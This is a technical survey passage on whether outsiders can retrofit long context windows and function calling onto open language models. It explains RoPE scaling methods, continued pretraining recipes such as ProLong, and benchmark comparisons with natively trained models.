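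*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) tests the use of images more directly, by measuring how much the loss changes when the image changes. The researchers trained encoder-free models with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. These picked up far less information about the layout of an image than models with a pretrained encoder, and making them larger did not help. But at production scale, encoder-free models scored about ten times as high, close to recent models with an encoder. The researchers list a pretrained language model, more image-text data and training in stages as possible reasons. If they are right, better training can make up for much of this architectural disadvantage as well.

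### Who wrote the data

Changing only a model's training data can also change what it learns from other models. DatologyAI's curated mixture includes synthetic examples, some of them made for particular skills. The baseline also involved distillation, since other models had rewritten many of the MAmmoTH-VL answers into longer ones with step-by-step reasoning. *20/20 Vision Language Models* evaluates the cleaning, the new proportions and the synthetic examples together, so the comparison can't show how much of the 11.7-point gain at 2B came from other models, though some of it probably did.

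Architecture experiments have a milder form of the same problem. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* used the same captions from Qwen2.5-VL-32B for every design, so the comparison is fair, but the scores might be lower with captions scraped from the web.

Developers also use distillation. The Qwen team used versions of Qwen2.5-VL to write fuller captions and transcribe document pages for Qwen3-VL, and used models to label its in-house images of text without human annotation. But a developer can distil from its own private models, while an outsider depends on models that others have released or sell access to.

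PixMo, the image dataset that Ai2 built for its first Molmo models, shows how far human annotators can replace a vision model as a source of training data. Annotators described images aloud and pointed at objects, as they did later for Molmo2. Molmo2-8B's results suggest that human annotation is enough for counting and pointing but not for college-level questions. Worked solutions to hard problems are slow and expensive for people to write, while stronger models can generate millions of them. Training two copies of a model on the same images, one with human answers and the other with model-written answers, would measure how much of a retrofit's quality comes from distillation.

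## How can a context window be stretched by changing position encoding?

Developers can lengthen a model's context window by changing the formula that encodes each token's position, sometimes with a few hundred steps of further training. The best of these changes keep the model's predictions stable on inputs four to sixteen times longer than those it was trained on. Using the extra text is harder, and models often fail at it without further training.

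### Rotary position embedding

In attention, a model compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and a higher score gives the earlier token more influence. The comparison alone ignores word order. The Llama and Qwen models, among many others, add it through rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE splits the d components of each query and key into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it about the origin. For a token at position m, pair j turns by the angle

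mθ_j, where θ_j = b^(−2j/d) and j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1

The base b is commonly 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, only the distance between them matters:

score = (1/√d) Σ |q_j| |k_j| cos((m − n)θ_j + φ_j)

where |q_j| and |k_j| are the lengths of pair j in the query and the key, and φ_j is the angle between them before rotation.

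If a model has d = 128, as LLaMA 7B does, and is trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the fast pairs complete many turns, so training covers all their angles. But 14 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn, and the slowest covers only 54 degrees. At a distance of 32,768 tokens, the slowest pair would turn by 217 degrees, which is far outside the range it covered in training.

The scores can then become extreme. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted curves of this form to random points over distances up to 2,048. The curves stayed between about −1 and 1 in that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it. On books longer than its 2,048-token window, LLaMA 7B's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose from 7.2 to over 1,000. Such a model can fail even when the answer is only 100 tokens back, because extreme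 scores for distant tokens disrupt everything else.

### From 8,192 to 32,768 tokens

Let L be the old length, L′ the new one and s = L′/L, which is 4 here. Position interpolation, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, divides every position by s:

m → m/s

Dividing every position by four turns position 32,000 into 8,000 and keeps every angle within the trained range. This reduces local detail, because neighbouring tokens are now a quarter of a position apart and the fastest pair turns by 14 degrees between them instead of 57. When Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B's context window fourfold and tuned the model, its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 76.1% to 73.2%. A sixteenfold extension lowered it to 64.7%. The team suggests that BoolQ may require close attention to word order.

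NTK-aware scaling, which a Reddit user called bloc97 posted in June 2023, raises the base instead (the name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn):

b′ = b · s^(d/(d − 2))

In the example, the base goes from 10,000 to about 40,900. The fastest pair keeps its speed and the slowest becomes exactly four times slower. But some of the other slow pairs don't slow down quite enough. Pair 56 reached 148 degrees in training and would now reach 173. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) note in *YaRN* that users therefore have to set s higher than the extension they want and usually find the best base by trial and error.

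YaRN, their own method, treats pairs according to r_j, the number of full turns that pair j makes within the old length:

r_j = Lθ_j / 2π

θ′_j = (1 − γ_j)θ_j/s + γ_jθ_j

where γ_j is 0 if r_j is below 1, 1 if r_j is above 32, and (r_j − 1)/31 in between. Here the 26 fastest pairs keep their speed, the 14 slowest become four times slower and the other 24 get a mixture. YaRN also divides all attention scores by a temperature t, given by

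√(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1

With s = 4, this makes the scores about 30% larger, which concentrates attention on the best matches. Peng and colleagues chose the thresholds and fitted the temperature formula by experiment on LLaMA models, so other models may need different values.

The methods slow the rotation by these factors in the example:

| Pair | Original tokens per turn | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
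| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 628 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 56 | 19,869 | 4 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A fixed s also changes how the model reads short inputs, which it can handle without scaling. Dynamic scaling avoids this by setting s to the current sequence length divided by L, with a minimum of 1.

### No training, or a few hundred steps

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA 7B, using ten long documents from a collection of mathematical papers. NTK-by-parts is YaRN without the temperature. The original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 4.05.

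| Method | 8,192 tokens, s = 4, no tuning | 32,768 tokens, s = 16, no tuning | 32,768 tokens, s = 16, 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position interpolation | 6.18 | over 100 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | over 10 | over 10 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 4.11 | over 10 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.65 | 3.45 | 2.77 |

Without tuning, only YaRN still works at the sixteenfold extension. With s = 4, NTK-aware scaling works at 4,096 tokens, with a perplexity of 3.84, but fails at 8,192, which fits the warning about setting s too low. Brief tuning fixes position interpolation almost completely, which means that much of YaRN's advantage is that it needs less training.

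The tuning takes little compute. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens in 256 hours on A100 chips, and to 131,072 in another 128 hours. But the change of formula is essential. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on longer text without it, the model could find a hidden number at most 2,560 tokens back after 10,000 steps, up from 2,048. With position interpolation, it reached 32,768 after 200 steps.

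The pass mark for that result was lenient, since a model had to find the number in only 20% of attempts at each distance. The number was also easy to spot, because the surrounding text repeated a few simple sentences about grass and sky.

### Low perplexity without long-range reading

Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and nearby text is enough to predict most of them, so a model can ignore everything outside its old window and still score well. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compared untuned YaRN with cutting the input to the old length. Both kept perplexity steady up to twice that length but failed to find information outside the old window. With the cut input as the baseline, YaRN closed almost none of the performance gap on this test.

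Gelberg and colleagues argue that some damage is unavoidable. Attention heads that match tokens by meaning rely mostly on the slow pairs, and any rescaling that keeps those pairs within their trained angles must slow them by at least a factor of s. This shifts the scores most at long distances, where the new text is. The argument shows that attention must change, but not how much ability the model must lose. In a half-billion-parameter model at twice its training length, untuned YaRN retrieved one requested item from among several in only 0.5% of trials, compared with 19.4% for NTK-aware scaling. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports better results for untuned YaRN, which improved scores on long inputs at up to four times the training length.

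Gelberg and colleagues instead propose removing position encoding altogether and retraining briefly at the original length. On three long-document tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 after this treatment, 20.0 with no change and 19.1 with untuned YaRN, so untuned YaRN can be slightly worse than doing nothing. The comparison between the two methods is uneven, because the team's method used 20 billion tokens of training and YaRN used none.

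In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), position interpolation cut Llama 2 7B's perplexity on arithmetic at 16,384 tokens from over 100 to 15.4, but the model still rarely gave the exact answer. Its perplexity on the answer digits alone was about 16, which is worse than the 10 it would get by guessing evenly among the ten digits.

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, defend perplexity as a measure. They extended Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens using several methods and the same billion tokens of training data, and found that perplexity tracked task scores closely among the tuned models that kept full attention. The two findings are compatible because perplexity can rank models with similar long-text training but can't show whether an untuned model uses distant text at all. Lu and colleagues also found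 that tuned models clearly beat untuned ones on long-context tasks.

Perfect retrieval of one planted sentence is weak evidence too. On InfiniteBench, a set of long-context tasks, Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, finds a hidden passkey 100% of the time but finds the value for a given key in a long list only 2.2% of the time.

The wording of the question also affects whether a model finds a distant passage. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found that models locate such a passage by a word it shares with the question. When the question only described the passage, success fell from 95% near the question to between 0 and 16% at distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. This held for every model tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. A test that plants a sentence repeating the question's key word therefore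 measures only the easiest kind of long-range reading, and natively trained models also fail the harder kind.

### Rarely trained distances

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, blame the weakness of native long windows on a shortage of practice. In a sequence of L tokens, the distance i occurs L − i times, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens contains the distance 2,047 just once. Short documents make the imbalance worse. Over a whole training corpus, the count is

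f(i) = Σ max(document length − i, 0)

In SlimPajama, a public pretraining corpus, with documents cut at 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,536 or more make up under 5% of the total.

The team trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters on this corpus, one with a 2,048-token window and one with a 4,096-token window. The model with the longer window could retrieve hidden numbers across 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after about 100 billion occurrences of that distance in training. This suggests that how often a distance occurs in training matters more than the nominal window, although two small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

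Their remedy, STRING, replaces rare distances with common ones when the model runs. With S = L/3 and W = 128, a distance D of S or more becomes

D → D − S + W

In Llama 3.1, a token 120,000 places back gets the rotation for a distance of about 76,400 places. A token 50,000 places back gets the same rotation as one 6,437 places back, so the method loses some information about order.

STRING requires no training, and the gains were large for big models. At 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks, it raised Llama 3.1 70B from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2 72B from 53.7 to 84.6. Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 77.0 to 80.0. The InfiniteBench average of Llama 3.1 70B rose by 11.6 points, but 8.2 of those came from the key-value task, where its score rose to 76.1%. Its score on questions about long English texts rose by only three points.

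Rare distances probably aren't the whole explanation. An and colleagues also set four other methods, including YaRN, to avoid the last third of the distances, and none of them improved Llama 3.1 8B on RULER. Whatever the cause, outsiders can apply STRING to a native model once its weights are public. A developer who tested Llama 3.1 70B only without STRING would have underestimated by 15 points what it could score on RULER.

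### Stretched windows against trained ones

More recent methods narrow the gap further, though mostly in tests run by their developers. *AdaRoPE* (2026) extends Llama 3 8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by tuning only the rotation frequencies and scaling factors, on as few as 100 samples. It beats YaRN on long-context tasks. *MrRoPE* (2026) reports that its method, which extends the window without training, approaches or exceeds specialised fine-tuned models on InfiniteBench. The STRING results show that one retrieval task can account for most of a gain in the InfiniteBench average.

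Models still have difficulty with inputs longer than those they were tuned on. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), training with a randomised version of YaRN instead of the ordinary one raised average scores at such lengths from 59.3 to 72.7, from 38.2 to 43.8 and from 78.3 to 91.4 in three sets of results.

Oskin's method goes furthest without changing any weights. It keeps the last 8,192 tokens in place, stores everything older outside the model, and looks up passages that share unusual words with the request. It then re-rotates their keys so that they appear at positions within the trained window. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scores 70.8 with this method, 69.9 with ordinary full attention and 14.8 with the recent tokens alone, so the share recovered is slightly above 1. On Mistral 7B at 32,000 tokens, however, the method scores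 67.8 and full attention 75.5. Both models had already been trained at the tested lengths, so these scores don't show how well the method would work on a model trained only on short text. The method also found planted codes in at least 99% of trials at up to a million tokens, but this is an easy search that relies on matching words.

Developers use the same formulas for their own models' windows. According to Peng and colleagues, Meta raised the base to 1 million for Code Llama, and the first Qwen 7B used dynamic NTK-aware scaling. *Randomized YaRN* cites the Qwen team's 2025 work as an example of YaRN's wide adoption. YaRN can be applied during training or only when the model runs, which affects the size of the gap. An outsider can match a window that relies on a run-time setting by changing the same setting, but needs long documents and compute to match one that the developer produced by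 training on long documents.

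## Does cheap continued pretraining match developers' long-context models?

A small amount of continued pretraining nearly matches the developer's long-context model at 8 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens. ProLong, which a university team extended with 40 billion tokens of training, beats Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on six of the seven groups of tasks in HELMET, a broad set of long-document tests. ProLong does worse than Llama on RULER, where most tasks involve finding planted items, and neither model can reliably reason across a whole novel. Extensions that use similarly small amounts of training also work to some degree at up to a million tokens, but published tests compare them mostly with one another, not with native models built for that length.

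### Developers also extend their models late

Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, mainly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. It then lengthened the context window to 128,000 tokens in six stages, training on about 800 billion tokens. Before each increase, Meta checked that the model had regained its scores on short tasks and could find a planted sentence anywhere in the current window.

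Developers leave training on long sequences until late because attention over them takes a lot of compute. Xiong and colleagues at Meta reported in 2023 that adding long sequences late was about as effective as using them from the start, and took less compute. If so, timing explains little of any gap between retrofitted and native long-context models, and most of the gap comes from differences in resources.

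Newer models follow the same pattern. The developer's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training sequences that grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally 1 million. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes extending the context window from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps, each using 50 to 63 billion training tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, only about 90 billion of these training tokens were long documents and other material added for the extension. The rest came from the previous stage's data mixture.

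Developers use widely different amounts of long-context training data. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a long-context dataset of about 117 billion tokens, while Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, note that some leading models use around a trillion. A retrofit with 40 billion tokens has about a third as many as Arcee's dataset and a twentieth as many as Meta used.

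### What the tests measure

RULER uses synthetic text, so testers can make it any length. *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) sorts RULER's tasks into four groups: retrieving planted facts, tracing chains of variable assignments, combining information from across the text, and answering questions among distracting passages. Eight of the 13 tasks are in the first group, so the average score depends heavily on finding exact strings.

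HELMET's tasks are closer to ordinary use and include answering questions from retrieved passages or whole books, learning a classification task from many examples, summarising legal documents and giving citations. Its re-ranking task, in which the model lists the ten passages most relevant to a query, depends more on meaning than on exact wording.

NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) tests whether a model can match a question to a passage by meaning when the two share no keywords. For example, the text might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

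LongBench v2 and NoCha test reasoning across a document. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions, which *RBS-Attention* (2026) describes as covering short, medium and long tasks. NoCha pairs a true claim about a recent novel with a false one, and a model must judge both correctly to pass, so random guessing scores 25%.

### Forty billion tokens

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, built ProLong from Llama 3 8B, which had a context window of 8,000 tokens. They trained it on 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 64,000, then on 20 billion more in sequences of up to 512,000, raising the base of the position encoding each time. The two stages took 2,200 and 12,200 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $43,000 in total at $3 an hour. They then trained the model to follow instructions on another billion tokens of short chat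 conversations.

The team used trials of 5 billion tokens each to help choose the data. The best mixture was about 60% long documents, split between books and code repositories, and 40% short ones. Training only on long documents gave the lowest perplexity on books but made the model worse at long-document tasks after instruction tuning.

Better data and a larger training budget both raised re-ranking scores, averaged here over lengths of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The team first applied an earlier recipe by Fu and colleagues to Llama 3 8B, using 5 billion tokens. The resulting model found planted sentences perfectly but scored only 23.1 on re-ranking. Better data raised that to 29.4 with the same number of tokens. The finished ProLong, trained with the larger budget, scored 38.5, compared with 37.0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

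Training on sequences longer than the target also helped. A 64,000-token checkpoint scored 28.0 on re-ranking after training on 4 billion more tokens at that length, and 32.9 after training on 4 billion at 512,000. Both tests used 64,000-token inputs. Gao and colleagues suggest that longer documents give a model more training at any given distance between tokens, which fits An and colleagues' explanation of why native long windows are weak. Arcee saw a similar effect in its small model, Trinity Nano. Its score for finding one planted item among many at 128,000 tokens was 0.38 after training at that length and 0.548 after training at 256,000.

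Other recipes use still less data. LongRoPE2 (Shang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) extends Llama 3 8B to a context of 128,000 tokens with 10 billion training tokens. It searches for how much to slow the rotation of each rotary pair, judging candidates by how well the model predicts tokens that depend on distant text. The team reports an effective length of 128,000 tokens, which Meta's own extension does not reach. *PolicyLong* (2026) extends Qwen2.5-3B from a context of 32,000 tokens to 128,000 with 4 billion training tokens.

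### ProLong against Llama 3.1

| Test | ProLong 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELMET: recall of listed values | 98.8 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| HELMET: answers from retrieved passages | 63.2 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| HELMET: learning from examples | 86.5 | 83.9 | 81.4 |
| HELMET: re-ranking | 22.5 | 14.0 | 24.5 |
| HELMET: questions about long texts | 43.9 | 43.2 | 56.3 |
| HELMET: summaries | 29.2 | 27.0 | 31.6 |
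| HELMET: citation | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| HELMET average | 49.4 | 46.5 | 49.7 |
| RULER | 71.9 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| InfiniteBench average | 48.0 | 46.7 | 43.7 |
| NoCha, under 75,000 tokens | 28.4 | 17.3 | 42.0 |
| NoCha, 75,000 to 127,000 tokens | 17.0 | 16.4 | 25.0 |

All these tests except NoCha were at 128,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues stress that ProLong used only 5% as many long-context tokens as Llama 3.1. That percentage is based on the 800 billion long-context tokens Meta reported for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the ratio for the 8B model is less certain.

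ProLong's lead on HELMET probably somewhat overstates its advantage. The ProLong team chose its recipe using tasks from six of the benchmark's seven groups, and the model leads in exactly those six. It trails on citation, the one group not used to choose the recipe, but both models score so low there that the difference means little.

Results on InfiniteBench support the same conclusion. ProLong's higher average comes entirely from one task, looking up a value in a long list, where it scores 92.8 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 55.0. That task closely resembles the recall task that guided ProLong's development. On the other eight tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averages 45.6 and ProLong averages 42.4. However, *CoPE* (2026) found that results on one of those eight, a search for particular numbers, hardly depend on length, so that task is a weak test of long-context ability.

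ProLong's clearest loss is on RULER. Gao and colleagues consider RULER unreliable because it covers few types of tasks and ranks Llama 3.1 70B below the 8B version. But An and colleagues raised the 70B model's score by 15 points just by replacing rarely trained distances, so its low score may reflect a real weakness. HELMET also produces odd rankings, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 38.4, well below both 8B models.

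RULER scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap ProLong recovers. A reasonable floor is 14.8, the score Llama 3.1 8B got in Oskin's tests with only its most recent 8,192 tokens, because Llama 3's original window was about that long. Using the scores in the table, ProLong recovers 86% of the gap between that floor and the native model's score. The native score is uncertain, however, and using Oskin's figure of 69.9 would raise the share to 104%.

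The two 8B models are also at parity on NoCha, but both do poorly. Between 75,000 and 127,000 tokens, they score below the 25% expected from guessing. ProLong does better on shorter books, but its 28.4% is only just above chance. Llama 3.1 70B scores 42.0% on those books, even though its HELMET average is almost the same as ProLong's. Long training can let a small model find passages throughout a book without enabling it to work out what they imply together.

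Developers' newer small models don't clearly set a higher standard for long-context performance. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives RULER averages over lengths up to 64,000 tokens of 79.4 for Instella-MoE, 80.2 for OLMo-3-7B and 78.6 for SmolLM3-3B. Instella-MoE had scored 83.9 before a final stage that improved its scores on short tasks but reduced its long-context ability. Developers have to balance many abilities, so an outsider who cares only about long documents may be able to get better long-document results from the same model.

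### From 128,000 tokens to a million

In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia and the University of Illinois extended the context window of Llama 3.1 8B to 1, 2 and 4 million tokens. They trained each of these UltraLong models on only a billion tokens, using YaRN to rescale positions. This took 5 to 13 hours on 256 H100 chips, or about 1,300 to 3,300 chip-hours. They then tuned the models on 100,000 short examples, whose answers they had improved with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

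UltraLong started from a model that already handled 128,000 tokens, so it benefited from Meta's long-context training. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) raises a similar objection, that work on vision models that start with long context windows may only adapt an existing ability to new data instead of extending it.

Xu and colleagues report RULER averages over all lengths up to 128,000, 512,000 and 1 million tokens, which hide how far scores fall at the longest lengths. If the first average covers RULER's six usual lengths, and the others add 256,000, 512,000 and 1 million, then

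mean at 256,000 and 512,000 = (8 × average to 512,000 − 6 × average to 128,000) / 2

score at 1 million = 9 × average to 1 million − 8 × average to 512,000

| Model | Average up to 128,000 | Mean at 256,000 and 512,000 | At 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.3 | 8 | 6 |
| ProLong 8B | 88.9 | 52 | 4 |
| Gradient 8B | 82.4 | 72 | 62 |
| UltraLong 8B, 1M version | 86.6 | 67 | 59 |
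| UltraLong 8B, 4M version | 84.2 | 67 | 62 |

The last two columns are accurate to about a point. They look plausible, since ProLong fails only beyond its 512,000-token window. UltraLong extends the range of Llama 3.1 8B, which almost completely fails beyond 128,000 tokens. But UltraLong's scores at a million tokens are more than 20 points below its average at ordinary lengths.

Gradient, an earlier community model, extended Llama 3's 8,000-token window by training on 1.4 billion tokens. By this calculation, it retrieves at least as well as UltraLong at the longest lengths, so retrieval across a million tokens doesn't require a developer's long training. But it does much worse on LV-Eval, which tests question answering based on one or several passages. For inputs up to 128,000 tokens, Gradient scores 14.1, compared with 26.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 28.1 for the 1M version of UltraLong. Instruction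 tuning may explain part of UltraLong's advantage over Llama 3.1 8B, since Llama 3.1 8B already accepts inputs of that length.

The 4-million-token claim has much weaker support. UltraLong retrieved a planted passkey perfectly at that length, but its RULER tests stopped at a million tokens. The other extensions in the study were also community models, so the results show which low-compute recipe works best, but not how close any of these models comes to a native one.

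Some developers use similar shortcuts to reach their longest context windows. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a model trained on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and its results at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens come from YaRN alone. As in the earlier tests of untuned scaling, the model in *EngGPT2* (2026) lost accuracy sharply on longer inputs until it was trained on some long documents.

### Whether more training would help

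ProLong's results might suggest that most of Meta's 800 billion tokens were unnecessary. Qiao and colleagues found steady gains from much longer training, though in smaller models. They used a version of perplexity, called LongPPL, that counts only tokens a reference model predicts well from the whole document and much worse from the nearest few thousand tokens. From 109 training runs, they fitted the law

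ln(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^(β_s) + B_l/D_l^(β_l) + C

where N is the number of parameters, D_s the number of tokens in short-text pretraining and D_l the number in long-context training. The other symbols are fitted constants. Because the terms are added, an increase from 40 billion to 800 billion long-context tokens would lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one.

The law correctly predicted the progress of a 1.22-billion-parameter model trained on about 100 billion long-context tokens, more than eight times the largest amount used to fit it. RULER scores at 32,000 tokens were still rising when training ended, mainly on retrieval tasks of medium difficulty. The benefit generally persisted after the team extended the window to 128,000 tokens and after fine-tuning, including on web-search and tool-use tasks. The law can't hold indefinitely, because the fitted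 C is negative and would eventually imply a loss below zero.

These gains fit ProLong's results. More long-context training seems to help most with the kind of retrieval that RULER measures, where ProLong trails. On many HELMET tasks, good data can make up for less of this training.

Instruction tuning on a large amount of short data can undo some of the gains from long-context training. Gao and colleagues found that short conversations were enough for ProLong, and that making half of the tuning data synthetic long examples reduced its average score from 55.7 to 43.3. But they used only a billion tokens of conversations, and suggested that a larger set of short examples might damage long-context ability. Apertus 1.5's long-context retrieval did deteriorate after about 159 billion tokens of fine-tuning on sequences of at most 16,384 tokens, and its developers had to add another round of tuning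 on long inputs.

Outsiders' results also depend on the developer's architecture. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that seemingly minor design choices change how well a model's context window can later be extended. It compares two designs, extended at several points between 70 billion and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, and finds a fairly consistent difference between them. A retrofitter can't change those choices without much more training, but the same choices would also limit the developer's own extension.

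### Native models at a million tokens

DeepSeek-V4 is a more demanding standard for very long inputs. DeepSeek itself tested it on MRCR, where the model must return one particular reply from a long conversation containing several similar requests, and on CorpusQA, which is closer to real document work. All the scores below are for inputs of a million tokens.

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
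| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum reasoning | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |

DeepSeek-V4's retrieval is very stable up to 128,000 tokens and gets worse beyond that, so native training doesn't remove the difficulty of long inputs either. Reasoning before answering adds 39 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's MRCR score, far more than the 9 points that separate that model from Claude Opus 4.6. A retrofitted model would therefore need similar reasoning training for a fair comparison, because otherwise most of the gap might be unrelated to the context window.

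In DeepSeek's own LongBench v2 tests of its models before post-training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 51.5 and the older DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 40.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 44.7 with less than half the parameters of V3.2. The newer models also have better data and a different architecture, so the improvement can't be attributed to their longer window alone.

The architecture may be the hardest part to retrofit for a context of a million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 kilobytes of keys and values per token, or 131 gigabytes for a million tokens. An 80-gigabyte H100 cannot hold that much, even without the model's weights. DeepSeek-V4 needs less memory because it compresses groups of 4 or 128 tokens into single entries, and its developer trained it to work with them. Someone extending an ordinary model could change its position encoding with little compute, but would still need the full amount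 of memory or have to retrain the model's attention.

### Larger models

ProLong and LongRoPE2 are 8-billion-parameter models, and the larger models described here were extended by their own developers. We can therefore only infer whether outsiders could match a native 70-billion-parameter model at 128,000 tokens. The cost should be manageable for a company. If compute grows in proportion to parameters, the ProLong recipe would take about 126,000 H100-hours, or roughly $380,000, for a 70B model and cost about $2.2 million for a 405B model.

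There is also no obvious technical reason for parity to disappear at this size. Arcee found that model size affected how easily the context window could be extended, and its results seem to favour larger models. Trinity Large was not built for a million tokens but scored 0.42 at that length on finding one planted item among many. A retrofitted 70B model would also start with stronger reasoning than an 8B model, and NoCha seems to test mostly reasoning.

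A well-funded retrofitter could therefore probably match developers' larger models at 128,000 tokens as well, at least on retrieval and ordinary document questions. At a million tokens, there is evidence only for basic retrieval, where UltraLong and Gradient can find many planted items. Without their scores on MRCR or CorpusQA, there is no good estimate of how much of DeepSeek-V4's ability they match.

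## Do function-calling fine-tunes match native tool-use training?

The best third-party fine-tunes match even much larger natively trained models on single function calls. They also do well in multi-turn conversations that resemble their training data, but they often fall behind when the tools or the required call format are unfamiliar. Salesforce's fine-tune xLAM-2-8B scores 69.1% on a widely used test of multi-turn conversations, compared with 33.0% for the natively trained Qwen3-8B. On ACEBench, which uses different prompts and its own call format, xLAM-2-8B scores 34.8% and Qwen3-8B scores 65.9%.

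Developers can also add tool use late, as Meta did with Llama 3, so timing probably explains little of any gap.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a shop gives a model two tools. The description of the first contains a name, `get_order`, a sentence explaining that it looks up an order, and one required argument, `order_id`, which must be a string. The second tool, `cancel_order`, takes an `order_id` and a `reason`. A customer asks to cancel order 1182 because she chose the wrong size. The model has both descriptions in its prompt and outputs a structured request:

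`{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1182"}}`

The model can't run the function itself, so a separate program reads the request, runs the function and adds the result, say `{"status": "pending"}`, to the model's input. If the shop's rules allow customers to cancel pending orders, the model should now call `cancel_order`, wait for the result and tell the customer. The model should have asked for the order number if she had left it out, and called no function if she had asked for a poem.

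### What the benchmarks test

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard benchmark for function calling in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Its single-turn questions test whether a model picks the right tool and fills in the arguments correctly. As *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains, the scoring program parses each call into a syntax tree, so harmless differences in formatting don't count as errors but a wrong data type does. Other questions offer no suitable tool, and the model should not call one. Version 3 added conversations in which the model must keep track of earlier turns. Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* documentation.

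In τ-bench, the model works as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline and must follow the company's rules, while another language model plays the customer. τ²-bench adds a telecom company and lets the customer use tools too.

Single tool calls under normal conditions no longer separate models well. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports an average success rate of 97.9% for seven models under these conditions. With disturbances, the models' overall scores fell to between 66% and 77%. Corrupted or incomplete tool results lowered scores the most, to an average of 45.5%.

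### How outsiders make training data

Salesforce's first pipeline, APIGen, produced 60,000 single-turn examples. ToolACE has 11,300 conversations, but only 509 have more than one turn, and both the tools and their results are synthetic. The Hammer fine-tunes were trained with function names masked, so that they had to rely on the functions' descriptions. This addresses a weakness, since *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that small models choose tools largely by name.

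*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended APIGen to long conversations. A language model first proposes a task, consisting of a customer's request, the calls that would fulfil it and the expected answer. A program checks the format, runs every call in a simulated shop or airline and tests whether the calls break the company's rules. A committee of language models then votes on whether the calls do what the customer asked. Rejected tasks go back to the first model with feedback, which raised the success rate from 28% to 70%. Next, one model plays the customer and GPT-4o plays the agent, and the team keeps only the conversations that reach the correct outcome. The team published 5,000 of these conversations and used this kind of data to train the xLAM-2 models.

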